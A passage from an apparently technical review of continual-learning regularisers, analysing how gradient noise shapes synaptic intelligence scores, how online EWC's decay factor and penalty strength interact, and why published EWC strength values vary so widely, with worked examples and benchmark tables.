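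The penalty is correct for the direction in which the weights travelled but far too strong for θ₂ alone. Moving θ₂ by 1 raises the old loss by 0.5 but adds a penalty of 5. Zenke and colleagues say that when the loss curves in only one direction, as here, the scores equal the diagonal of the Hessian. In fact, the scores are proportional to the diagonal, and only before the division. Damping of 0.1 gives scores of 2.4 and 0.45, which restores part of the difference.

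Adding scores over several tasks introduces another error. Zenke and colleagues derive the penalty for two tasks only and rely on experiments for longer sequences. With the three losses from the previous section, ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², and again c = 1 and no damping, the weight after task A is 0 and its score is 0.5. Training on B then moves the weight to 0.5. The loss on B falls from 0.5 to 0.125 over a squared distance of 0.25, so B adds 1.5 to the score, bringing it to 2.

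The correct total is 1, half the combined curvature of the two losses. SI's total is too high because B's loss still slopes at 0.5, so the drop reflects that slope as well as the curvature. Training on C then ends at 0.8, compared with 1 for joint training.

To correct this, Park and colleagues propose subtracting the rise in the old penalty from the drop in B's loss before dividing, then using the result as the new total instead of adding it to the old score. In the example, this gives (0.375 − 0.125) / 0.25 = 1, and training on C ends at the right value.

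### How noise enters the score

These calculations assume exact gradients. In practice, SI uses the same batch estimate of the gradient both to update the weights and to measure how much the update reduced the loss.

Let a weight's true gradient be g and its batch estimate be g + σ, where σ is noise with an average of zero. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, the weight moves by −(g + σ), and SI adds (g + σ)² to its running sum, which averages g² plus the noise variance. The correct contribution, g(g + σ), averages g². With a true gradient of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, SI adds an average of 1.01 per step instead of 0.01.

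Zenke and colleagues recognised that noise inflates the scores and suggested choosing a smaller c to compensate, which would be enough only if noise inflated every score by the same factor. A second weight with the same gradient but a noise variance of 0.1 would score only 0.11, about a ninth as much as the first, even though both weights lowered the loss equally. The ranking of the weights therefore depends mainly on their noise.

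Benzing measured this effect by computing the gradient for the score on a second, independent batch, which removes the bias. On permuted MNIST, the bias contributed five to six times as much to SI's summed scores as the rest did. The corrected sum almost matched one computed from full-data gradients, so the correction appears to work. Both sums still exceeded the true drop in the loss, because multiplying the gradient by the step ignores curvature within the step.

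Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, found a similar pattern in networks that classify emotions from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. As they reduced the batch size, gradient variance and SI's path integral both grew, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.91 on two datasets. Smaller batches also mean more steps for the same amount of data, so part of the path integral's growth may come from summing more terms. Peire and colleagues worry that noisy recordings could lead SI to protect weights that respond to noise rather than to emotion.

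The noise also carries useful information. Near the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradients of individual examples still differ. Their variance is therefore almost equal to their mean square, which is the empirical Fisher. The gradient of a batch of b examples has about 1/b of this variance, so by adding up the noise, SI accidentally collects something close to the quantity EWC uses.

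### Adam and the square root of the Fisher

The relationship to the Fisher depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Zenke and colleagues used Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. It moves the weight by −ηm/√v, leaving aside small corrections. With the usual settings, the latest gradient makes up a tenth of m, so SI adds

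η [0.1(g + σ)² + 0.9(g + σ)m_old] / √v

at each step, where m_old is the average from the previous step.

Benzing simplifies this in two stages. The first assumes that the noise is much larger than the gradient, so the squared term dominates. The noise in the other term averages out over many steps because m_old does not depend on the latest batch. SI's running sum is then roughly proportional to the sum of (g + σ)²/√v over training.

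The remaining assumption is that this sum is proportional to √v at the end of training, with the same factor for every weight. Because v usually falls during training, dividing by √v makes later steps count more, much as recent gradients count more in v. Benzing tests this assumption experimentally but does not prove it. At small batch sizes, v is approximately proportional to the Fisher, so SI's score is approximately proportional to the square root of the Fisher.

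A scaling argument makes the square root plausible. If all of one weight's gradients double, its squared gradients quadruple and √v doubles, so SI's running sum doubles while the Fisher information quadruples. A weight with 100 times the Fisher information of another gets only about 10 times the SI score, so SI spreads protection more evenly than EWC.

In Benzing's experiments, SI's scores correlated with √v at almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first task of a sequence built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR figure was lower because SI divides by the squared movement of each weight. On permuted MNIST, the weights moved so little that the damping term made up nearly all of the denominator, so the division had almost no effect. Correlations fell on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty influenced the updates, but returned to nearly 1 in two control runs with a weaker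 penalty or none.

Li and colleagues later provided some support for treating v as a Fisher estimate. They replaced the diagonal Fisher with Adam's v in five applications and got similar performance. The results could have differed, because v squares the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, and it includes gradients from earlier weights. They tested v itself, so their results do not explain why its square root should work as an importance score, and Benzing found no clear justification for the square root in the settings tested.

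With plain gradient descent, the square root disappears. SI then adds up squared gradients multiplied by the learning rate, as Zenke and Laborieux also show. This sum is closer to the Fisher itself but gives more weight to the start of training, when gradients tend to be large.

Under either optimiser, the sum also grows with the number of steps. A task with twice as much data gets roughly twice the protection over the same number of epochs, and an easy task gets less because its gradients shrink quickly. Benzing suggests, without testing it, that this could explain why SI forgot more when easy tasks came first in a large comparison by De Lange and colleagues.

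### Removing the noise, and keeping only the noise

Benzing's main experiment compares three versions of SI. The ordinary version uses one batch for both the update and the score. The unbiased version takes the gradient for the score from an independent batch. The bias-only version uses the difference between the two batch gradients, which cancels the true gradient and leaves only noise to multiply the weight's update. If SI worked by measuring how much each weight lowers the loss, the bias-only version should perform poorly.

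The comparison also includes Second-Order Synapses (SOS), Benzing's corrected variant of SI. At ordinary batch sizes, SOS uses √v as its score. At a batch size of 2,048, it instead squares the difference between two independent batch gradients, because squaring a single large-batch gradient gives a worse estimate of the Fisher.

Permuted MNIST here has ten tasks and is domain-incremental. Split CIFAR has six tasks of ten classes each and is task-incremental. The figures are average final accuracy, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

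| Score | Batch size | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 256 | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 256 | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, unbiased | 256 | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| SOS | 256 | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| SI | 2,048 | 96.2% | 70.0% |
| SOS | 2,048 | 97.1% | 74.4% |

Removing the bias made SI worse on both benchmarks, while keeping only the bias did not hurt performance on either and slightly improved it on split CIFAR. Unlike the original rationale for SI, a link to the Fisher information can explain these results.

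The large-batch results support the same conclusion. Larger batches have less noise, so they should make the path integral more accurate and improve SI. Instead, SI's accuracy fell by 1.0 point on permuted MNIST and 4.4 points on split CIFAR. Benzing also changed the learning rate on permuted MNIST and the number of passes through the later CIFAR tasks, which could have affected accuracy. But SOS lost almost nothing under the same conditions, so SI's importance scores must account for most of its decline.

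Despite these results, credit for lowering the loss may still be a useful measure of importance. The unbiased version reached 96.3% on permuted MNIST, while a penalty with the same score for every weight reached only about 88% in Benzing's tests.

The unbiased scores are also noisy, which may have made the comparison unfair to them. In the example with a gradient of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the product of two independent estimates averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 1. A permuted MNIST task takes about 4,700 steps, so the average over the whole task would have a standard error of about 0.015, larger than the 0.01 it is meant to measure. Setting negative totals to zero then makes some of this noise count as importance. A fairer test of the original idea would score the weights with full-data gradients, but Benzing used those only to check the summed contributions.

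The evidence also comes from only two image benchmarks, with three runs on permuted MNIST and ten on split CIFAR. With plain gradient descent and momentum on permuted MNIST, SI again beat its unbiased version, though some runs diverged. Gradient noise therefore seems likely to account for most of SI's success at ordinary batch sizes, but it is still unclear how useful an accurate path integral is.

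### The link to memory aware synapses

Unlike SI, the related method memory aware synapses (MAS) needs no labels to compute its scores. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the gradient of the network's squared output length with respect to that weight, averaged over the old inputs. Benzing argues that MAS, too, approximates the square root of the Fisher information.

If a network classifies its training data confidently, one class dominates the output, and the MAS score is roughly proportional to E|g|, the average absolute gradient of the log-probability. The Fisher is E[g²], the average squared gradient. If each weight's gradients are normally distributed around a mean near zero, E|g| is about 0.8 times the square root of the Fisher.

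This relationship holds only if the gradients of different weights have similarly shaped distributions. A weight whose gradient is always 1 or −1 has E|g| = 1 and E[g²] = 1. A weight whose gradient is 10 or −10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest also has E[g²] = 1, but its E|g| is only 0.1. MAS would give much less protection to a weight like this, which matters only for rare inputs.

The approximation held fairly well in Benzing's experiments, with correlations of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and almost 1 on split CIFAR. For these correlations, Benzing used the predicted probabilities as the output, whereas the MAS code appears to use logits. Liu and Chang criticise the logit version for protecting large negative logits, but Benzing found the same accuracy with both.

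| Score | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The similar accuracies fit the theory, but EWC, which uses no square root, does almost as well. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about whether the square root's more even protection helps.

Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, directly tested more even protection by moving every score a quarter of the way towards the average for its group of weights. With this change, SI's accuracy was 1.2 points higher on 20-task permuted MNIST and 0.8 points lower on a task-incremental split of CIFAR-100. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each came from five runs.

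Aryal then varied the number of examples used to compute the scores for EWC and MAS on permuted MNIST. With EWC, evening out the scores gained 19.6 points when they came from 10 examples but lost 0.4 with 1,000, so the benefit came from reducing sampling noise. With MAS, a gain of 1.1 points remained at 1,000 examples. Aryal takes this as a sign that even precise MAS scores don't accurately measure which weights need protection. But the strength setting was chosen for the unmodified scores, so retuning it might remove the gain. Aryal did not run this test on SI, whose scores come from the training steps rather than a separate sample.

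## How fast old importance should decay

SI and the single-penalty version of EWC both keep a running total of importance scores, which can only grow because the scores are never negative. Suppose every task has curvature 1 along some weight, and λ = 1. Training on the second task then moves that weight halfway to the task's optimum, training on the tenth moves it a tenth of the way, and training on the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way. Because a network of fixed size has a limited number of weights, most of them become hard to change after enough tasks.

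In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, with 50 hidden units, on 200 versions of permuted MNIST. One method they tested, a Bayesian relative of EWC called FOO-VB Diagonal, keeps all past evidence at full weight. By the end, its accuracy was only about 70% even on the task it had just learned. They call this failure catastrophic remembering.

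### The online EWC update

Online EWC starts from Huszár's single penalty, which treats the posterior after k − 1 tasks as a Gaussian centred on the latest weights, θ*ₖ₋₁. Its precision (one over the variance) for each weight is the total score F*ₖ₋₁. Online EWC multiplies this precision by the decay factor γ before using the Gaussian as the prior for task k, which gives the loss

L(θ) = Lₖ(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ γ F*ₖ₋₁,ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₖ₋₁,ᵢ)²

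When training ends, the new weights become the anchor. With λ = 1, the curvature of the whole loss at that point is the new task's Fisher information plus what remains of the old total, so the update is

F*ₖ = γ F*ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ

Unrolling it gives Fₖ + γFₖ₋₁ + γ²Fₖ₋₂ and so on. Setting γ = 1 restores the plain sum.

Schwarz and colleagues use decay to handle tasks that return. When a task comes back, the total already contains its old score, so adding a new one counts the task twice. Replacing the old score would require storing every task's score separately, so online EWC removes an average share of the total. If 50 tasks have contributed equally, one share is a fiftieth, which corresponds to γ = 0.98. This requires a signal that the task has changed, but not the identity of the returning task. Schwarz and colleagues add that decay frees capacity for new tasks and gradually removes the influence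 of a task the network never learned properly.

Implementations differ in where they put γ. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026), which trains controllers with online EWC, follows the formulas above. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* uses γ only when updating the total, arguing that a second γ in the penalty would discount earlier tasks twice. But the second γ multiplies every earlier task's score by the same amount, so it only rescales λ, reducing it by 5% at γ = 0.95 and by a factor of five at γ = 0.2. The placement matters most at γ = 0, where the formulas above reduce to fine-tuning but the version in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) still protects the previous task.

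### Decay as a wider prior

Multiplying a Gaussian's precision by γ divides its variance by γ and doesn't change its mean. At γ = 0.95, the variance of every weight grows by about 5% before each new task. This makes sense if the best weights may have moved since the last task, because the old data are then weaker evidence of where they are now.

Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024) illustrate the need for a wider prior with a toy problem in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*. A learner estimates the position of a point from noisy observations. Its posterior narrows as they accumulate, so its estimate adjusts slowly if the point then jumps. If the jump comes after 100 observations, a learner that began with a very wide prior needs 100 more to move its estimate halfway to the new position. With γ = 0.95 applied at each observation, it needs about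 14.

Choosing γ therefore means assuming how fast the optimum moves. Suppose the best value of a weight takes a random step between tasks and can be estimated from one task's data alone with an error of standard deviation 1. In standard tracking theory, the best long-run γ then satisfies (1 − γ)²/γ = q, where q is the variance of the steps. So γ = 0.95 suits steps with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and γ = 0.5 suits steps of about 0.7.

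Online EWC widens the prior on each weight in proportion to the prior's current variance. At γ = 0.95, a variance of 1 grows by about 0.05, and a variance of 0.01 by about 0.0005. The method thus assumes that the weights most important to past tasks have moved least, which could be wrong if the data shift affects the features the network relies on.

### How the decay factor and the strength interact

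If every task gives a weight the same score F, the total settles at F/(1 − γ), and the stiffness of the penalty settles at

λγF / (1 − γ)

The table gives this stiffness for λ = 1, as a multiple of one task's score. The half-life is the number of tasks it takes for an old score to lose half its influence.

| γ | Half-life in tasks | Stiffness while learning task 50 | Long-run stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
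| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 38.5 | 99 |
| 1 | none | 49 | no limit |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the long-run stiffness by about 5.2, so λ would have to fall to about a fifth of its value to keep the stiffness unchanged. Trying several values of γ at a fixed λ therefore tests the overall strength of the penalty as much as the length of its memory. The effect is smaller early in the sequence, and at the fiftieth task the same change multiplies the stiffness by only 2.2. Values of γ and λ that work well on 50 tasks may therefore make the penalty much too stiff on 500.

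Two pairs of λ and γ with the same long-run stiffness can still protect different weights. Both λ = 1 with γ = 0.95 and λ = 19 with γ = 0.5 give a stiffness of 19 to a weight that every task uses equally. They differ for a weight that mattered to only one task. Under λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, that task's score adds 0.95 to the weight's stiffness during the next task and still adds 0.36 after 20 tasks. Under λ = 19 and γ = 0.5, it adds 9.5 during the next task and almost nothing after 20. The high-λ pair therefore strongly protects weights that the last few tasks used, but leaves weights that only older tasks used free to change.

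Another way to limit stiffening is to average the importance scores across tasks. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) divides the sum by the number of tasks and clips each value at 0.001, which allows a higher λ. Averaging stops the stiffness from growing, but all past tasks still count equally in determining which weights to protect. With decay, tasks count equally only when γ = 1, and the stiffness then has no limit.

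All these figures assume that the tasks' scores are equal in size. Normalising each task's Fisher brings them closer to equal, but the scale used for normalising also affects λ. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* rescales every task's scores to the mean of the first task's, because a mean of 1 would have changed the penalty's effective strength by several orders of magnitude.

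### Tracking a moving optimum

In a hypothetical example, a network has a single weight θ whose optimum moves by d with every task, so task j has the loss ½(θ − jd)². All the curvatures equal 1, and λ = 1.

With γ = 1, the solution after k tasks is the mean of all k optima, (k + 1)d/2. It lags behind the latest optimum by d(k − 1)/2, which is 24.5d after 50 tasks and 99.5d after 200.

With γ below 1, the solution is a weighted mean in which each optimum counts γ times as much as the next one. In the long run, each new task moves the weight a fraction 1 − γ of the way to the new optimum. If the lag is ℓ when a task ends, it grows to ℓ + d when the optimum moves, and training reduces it to γ(ℓ + d). The lag stops changing when this equals ℓ, which gives

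ℓ = γd / (1 − γ)

The lag is d times the long-run stiffness, λγ/(1 − γ). With λ = 1, the lag is 19d at γ = 0.95 and d at γ = 0.5.

So far, faster decay looks better. Its cost appears once the data are noisy. Suppose each task has few examples, so the minimum of its loss misses the true optimum by a random error with variance 1. Fine-tuning takes on the whole of that error at each task. The plain mean of k tasks reduces the error variance to 1/k, and decay leaves it at (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) in the long run. Adding the squared lag gives the expected squared distance from the current true optimum:

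| γ | Optimum stays still | Moves 0.1 per task | Moves 1 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine-tuning) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 3.6 | 361 |

The best row is different for each kind of movement. At γ = 0.95, the weight is very accurate if the optimum stays still, but far worse than with no protection if the optimum moves quickly. The best γ depends on the ratio of movement to noise, which people seldom know before the data arrive.

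The table also assumes that only the current task counts. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) treats this as the main difference between continual learning, which, as usually defined, measures performance on all the data seen so far, and work on concept drift, which measures it only on the most recent data. If all past tasks count equally, the plain mean is still the best solution, however far the optimum has moved, because it minimises the sum of squared distances. Without noise, after 50 tasks the average loss over all of them is 104d² at γ = 1 and 380d² at γ = 0.5. On the newest task alone, the losses are 300d² and 0.5d². Decay therefore corrects for drift only when old tasks matter less than new ones. Otherwise it only causes forgetting, though a network that has run out of capacity may need to forget some of what it learned.

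### Fifty alphabets

Schwarz and colleagues tested online EWC on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as one task. They trained a small convolutional network on each task for 2,500 updates, going through the sequence up to five times in the same order. They searched over λ from 10 to 25 and γ from 0.7 to 0.99, and chose the settings that worked best after five passes. The figures are average accuracy over all alphabets, with standard deviations across five random task orders.

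| Method | Settings | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | 26.2% ± 4.6 | 60.7% ± 3.8 |
| EWC | λ = 12.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 76.0% ± 3.2 |
| Online EWC | λ = 17.5, γ = 0.95 | 70.0% ± 3.2 | 79.2% ± 1.9 |

A separate network for each alphabet averaged 88.3%. Most of the benefit over fine-tuning comes from having a penalty at all, since online EWC scores only about three points higher than ordinary EWC. Schwarz and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first alphabet while the network learned the other 49, and found no significant difference between online and ordinary EWC. The stronger argument for online EWC is that it needs less memory. They list 446,000 parameters for it, compared with 11.1 million for EWC with separate penalties.

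The chosen settings fit the arithmetic above. If each alphabet's scores are the same size, ordinary EWC has a total stiffness of 12.5 × 49, or about 610, while learning the fiftieth alphabet, and online EWC has a total of only about 306 despite its higher λ. The comparison does not isolate the effect of decay, because online EWC also moves the anchor and the table has no run with a moved anchor and γ = 1.

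The amount of training per task can also change which version is better. In a test on five permuted MNIST tasks with a very small network and untuned settings, ordinary EWC did better on every task after 500 or 1,000 updates per task. With 10,000 updates, ordinary EWC's hold on the early tasks made the most recent ones harder to retain, while online EWC retained the older tasks poorly. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that online EWC is often better when training converges, though it may not converge on hard problems.

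Schwarz and colleagues report that a lower γ can raise overall performance when tasks return, because more forgetting frees capacity and the network has another chance to learn what it lost. The effect was clearest in their larger system, progress and compress, which learns each task in a separate network and then distils it into one that online EWC protects. Even that system did best on Omniglot with slow decay, at γ = 0.99. They describe the benefit of lower γ as an observation from tuning and do not give a curve of accuracy against γ. They also found that both versions of EWC impaired new learning on Atari games.

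### When the strength should rise

Some theory supports the opposite conclusion. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, study a collection of linear regression tasks that appear in random order and can recur. The labels have no noise, and one set of weights solves every task perfectly. The penalty is uniform and always anchored to the latest solution.

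They prove that training on one task with such a penalty is equivalent to taking one gradient step on a related loss, and that a stronger penalty makes the step smaller. Training on a random sequence of tasks then works like stochastic gradient descent, with whole tasks in place of batches. Large early steps bring the weights near the shared solution quickly, and small later steps keep each task from undoing progress on the others.

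Earlier work without a penalty could only guarantee that the expected loss after k tasks falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4). Levinstein and colleagues guarantee (ln k)/k with a fixed strength of R²(ln k − 1), where R² measures the scale of the inputs. They reach 1/k, which no method can beat in the worst case, with a strength that rises over the sequence:

λₜ = (13R²/3) (k + 1) / (k − t + 2)

For k = 100, this starts at 4.3R², reaches only 8.4R² by the fiftieth task, and then climbs to 219R² at the last. The schedule requires knowing the sequence length in advance, and Levinstein and colleagues did not test it on standard benchmarks. They note that the scores in EWC and SI tend to start low and may grow during training. Their analysis suggests that this weak early penalty, which some researchers have treated as a flaw, could be useful in a long sequence.

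A shared perfect solution is a strong assumption. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) allow noisy labels and let each task have its own optimum, drawn at random around a common mean. They find that the best fixed regularization strength for a sequence of T tasks grows nearly in proportion to T, as T/ln T. If the tasks differ, any strength chosen without regard to T eventually gives worse results as the sequence gets longer. Experiments with noisy labels on 500 MNIST images showed roughly the same scaling, both in a linear model and in a network with 500 hidden units. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) extends the result to a form of continual classification.

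These results agree with the tracking table's column for a fixed optimum. The error keeps falling as 1/k with γ = 1 but stops falling at 0.026 with γ = 0.95. If each task is a noisy view of one fixed target, the network should average over as many tasks as possible, which means becoming stiffer.

The best rate of decay changes when the optimum moves. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, replace the penalty with a limited number of gradient steps per task, so a smaller step size acts like a stronger penalty. When tasks scatter around one mean, the best step size shrinks towards zero as (ln T)/T. When the optimum instead follows a sine wave, the best step size stays well above zero however long the sequence runs. In that case they also score the network only on tasks at the same point in the cycle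 as the latest one. Their result therefore reflects both the optimum's movement and the choice of scoring, as in the tracking example.

The scaling rules could save some tuning, but they are rough. For a move from 10 tasks to 1,000, Karpel and colleagues recommend multiplying the strength by 100, because other terms may outweigh the logarithm in practice. Karpel and Soudry keep the logarithm and reduce the step size by a factor of about 33. Both rules are for uniform penalties. Karpel and Soudry prove that a penalty with a separate score for each weight can outperform a uniform one by an arbitrarily large factor when the solution requires changing few weights, so the best strength for EWC or SI could scale differently.

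This theory is largely compatible with the observation that lower γ helps with returning tasks. Levinstein and colleagues assume that one set of weights solves every task, so learning one never requires giving up another. The networks in Schwarz and colleagues' experiments were short of capacity, and their first solutions could be poor. Making early learning easy to revise helps with both problems. But a constant γ below 1 caps the stiffness, and a network that has settled on good weights after several passes might do better if γ then rose towards 1. That schedule seems worth testing.

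### Learning the decay from the data

Instead of choosing γ in advance, a program can estimate it from the stream. Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, do this for the last layer of a network. A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Theirs keeps a Gaussian over the layer's weights and assumes that before each example the weights drift according to

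wₙ = γₙ wₙ₋₁ + noise of variance (1 − γₙ²)σ²

where σ² is the variance of the original prior. With γₙ = 1 nothing drifts, and in the regression version the method becomes ordinary Bayesian linear regression. With γₙ = 0 the weights return to the prior. After each prediction, the program sees the correct label and adjusts γₙ by a gradient step that would have made that label more probable. A sudden run of bad predictions therefore tends to lower γₙ and speed up learning.

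The Kalman filter and online EWC both use the symbol γ, but its effect is very different in each, so values from the two methods are not comparable. For a weight with a posterior variance of 0.01 and a prior variance of 1, online EWC with γ = 0.95 widens the variance to 0.0105. The Kalman filter with the same γ widens it to about 0.107 and also shrinks the mean by 5%.

Galashov and colleagues extend this drift model to all the weights of a network, with a separate γ for each layer or each weight, and pull the weights towards their initial distribution. They reason that a freshly initialised network can learn almost anything, so moving the weights part of the way back restores plasticity. This helps the network adapt to changing data, but it erases old knowledge by design. *Learning to Forget* (2026) similarly learns a separate decay rate for each weight from prediction errors. It decays the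 weights themselves, whereas online EWC decays only their protection, so the weights stay in place until new data change them.

Bonnet and colleagues set the length of the memory directly with metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty (MESU), which approximates the posterior given only the last N batches of data. Removing the oldest batch exactly would require storing it, so they assume that every batch in the window contributed equally and remove 1/N of the total. This amounts to a decay factor of about 1 − 1/N, with a pull towards the original prior. They show that with unlimited memory, each weight's variance shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and learning stops. With a finite N, the variance settles at a positive value that is smaller for weights with higher curvature. MESU treats every batch as a new task, so it needs no task boundaries.

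On the 200 permuted MNIST tasks, MESU averaged 91.4% on the tasks within its memory window, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for SI with the same kind of running total. The comparison somewhat favours MESU, because Bonnet and colleagues set its window to about five tasks, matching the span they scored, but tuned the other two methods for accuracy on the first ten tasks. For online EWC, this tuning gave λ = 2 and γ = 0.2, a decay so fast that a score keeps only 0.03% of its influence after five tasks. On Omniglot, the best γ was 0.95.

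## Why the strength setting is hard to choose

In theory, EWC's strength λ should be 1 when the old and new datasets are equal in size and the loss is an average over examples. Published values range from about 1 to 20,000. Much of this spread comes from how programs compute the importance scores rather than from how much protection the old data need.

### What sets the scale of λ

The penalty depends on λ multiplied by the scores. If one program's scores are all 100 times smaller than another's, it needs a λ 100 times larger to give the same protection.

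Averaging gradients over a batch is a common cause of small scores. Suppose that the gradient of one weight has mean μ and variance s² across the old examples. Squaring each example's gradient and then averaging gives μ² + s². Averaging the gradients of b examples first and then squaring gives, on average,

μ² + s²/b

Near an optimum of the old loss, the mean gradient μ is close to zero. Averaging gradients over a batch of b examples before squaring them therefore reduces the importance score from s², the variance of the per-example gradients, to about s²/b. With batches of 128, λ would have to rise from 100 to 12,800 to keep the penalty equally strong.

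Away from an optimum, no single factor corrects all the scores. If s² = 1 and μ = 0.1, the score falls from 1.01 to 0.018, a factor of 57, while the score of a weight with μ = 0 falls by a factor of 128. Batching therefore also shifts protection towards weights that had not finished training. Drawing labels from the network's own predictions avoids this problem, because μ is then zero whatever the weights are. Multiplying the batched score by b then gives the correct score on average.

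PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Van de Ven points out that the continual learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL square these combined gradients, so the batched version is probably the most common form of EWC in published work.

The right strength also depends on dataset size. If each task's Fisher is an average over its own examples, its weight should in theory be the number of examples in that task divided by the number in the new one. If a network learns 50 classes and then five more at a time, with the same number of images per class, the first Fisher should get ten times the weight of each later one. The usual running total weights them equally, so λ = 1 gives the first 50 classes a tenth of the protection they should have, and raising λ to 10 overprotects all the later classes.

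The right λ also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying every loss by 100 multiplies the squared gradients by 10,000 but the new loss only by 100, so λ must fall by a factor of 100. Wiest normalises each example's gradient, which makes the scores independent of the loss's scale. The new loss still grows by a factor of 100, however, so λ must rise by the same factor.

The table shows how λ must change to keep the same balance between old and new data.

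| Change in the calculation | Change needed in λ |
|---|---|
| Square the average gradient of 128 examples instead of each gradient | × 128 near an optimum |
| Add up squared gradients over 60,000 examples instead of averaging them | ÷ 60,000 |
| Use observed labels instead of sampled ones, with two classes and 99% confidence | × 99 |
| Multiply every loss by 100 | ÷ 100 |
| Leave out the factor of one half in the penalty | ÷ 2 |

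The number of past tasks has a similar effect, since a running total of scores over ten equal tasks is ten times as large as one task's scores. But under the theory, ten tasks should get ten times the protection, so lowering λ to compensate means choosing to favour new learning.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher

Van de Ven tested how much the way the Fisher is calculated matters by running EWC with five versions of it. The exact version computes a squared gradient for every class on every old example and weights it by the class's predicted probability. To reduce computation, a second version does the same on only 500 random examples. The sampled version draws one class per example from the predictions, the empirical version uses the observed label, and the batched version squares the combined gradient of 128 examples with their observed labels.

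Both benchmarks were task-incremental, with five tasks of two classes each. The networks trained with Adam for 2,000 updates per task. The table gives the total training time in seconds and the mean final accuracy, with standard errors, over 30 random seeds at the best λ for each version.

| Fisher | Split MNIST | Time | Split CIFAR-10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% ± 0.16 | 121 | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 972 |
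| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% ± 0.15 | 58 | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled label | 99.12% ± 0.12 | 101 | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12% ± 0.12 | 100 | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched | 99.11% ± 0.16 | 58 | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41% ± 0.88 | 53 | 69.53% ± 1.34 | 627 |

On split MNIST, the batched and exact versions reached practically equal best accuracies, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. The calculation above predicts this for a program that averages gradients, with the confidence effect adding to the factor of 128. Van de Ven's printed formula sums the gradients in each batch, which would have made the best λ smaller, so the formula probably does not match the code.

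On split CIFAR-10, the exact version was more accurate than the empirical one, but the standard errors make this difference only suggestive. The case for using 500 examples is stronger, because accuracy was close to the highest and it added 41 seconds to training, compared with 40 for the batched version and 345 for the exact version on all the data.

Van de Ven recommends that researchers describe how they compute the Fisher, avoid copying λ from another paper unless the implementations match, and choose an exact calculation on fewer examples over a cruder calculation on more examples.

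Copying a published λ is risky because the values vary widely between experiments. Schwarz and colleagues used 17.5 for online EWC on Omniglot. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) trained agents in simulated physics environments, recomputing the Fisher every 10,000 steps, and found that 25 worked best among values from 12 to 175. Liu and Chang, who use reversed logits and PyCIL, tried values from 1,000 to 50,000 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy peaked between 10,000 and 20,000 and then declined gradually. They conclude that their method is not sensitive to λ, but the range that worked best on CIFAR-100 may not work best on another dataset.

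### How large a strength the optimiser can handle

A λ that suits the data may still be too large for the learning rate. Near the minimum of the combined loss, suppose that a weight has curvature h under the new loss and importance score F. The total curvature is h + λF, and each step of plain gradient descent changes the weight's distance e from the minimum to

e′ = (1 − η(h + λF)) e

where η is the learning rate. The distance shrinks only if the factor in front of e lies between −1 and 1, which requires

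η(h + λF) < 2

If the product is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum at every step but still settles. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. The table uses h = 1, F = 10, η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

| λ | Learning rate × curvature | Factor per step | Distance after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | almost 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
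| 2.5 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 110 |

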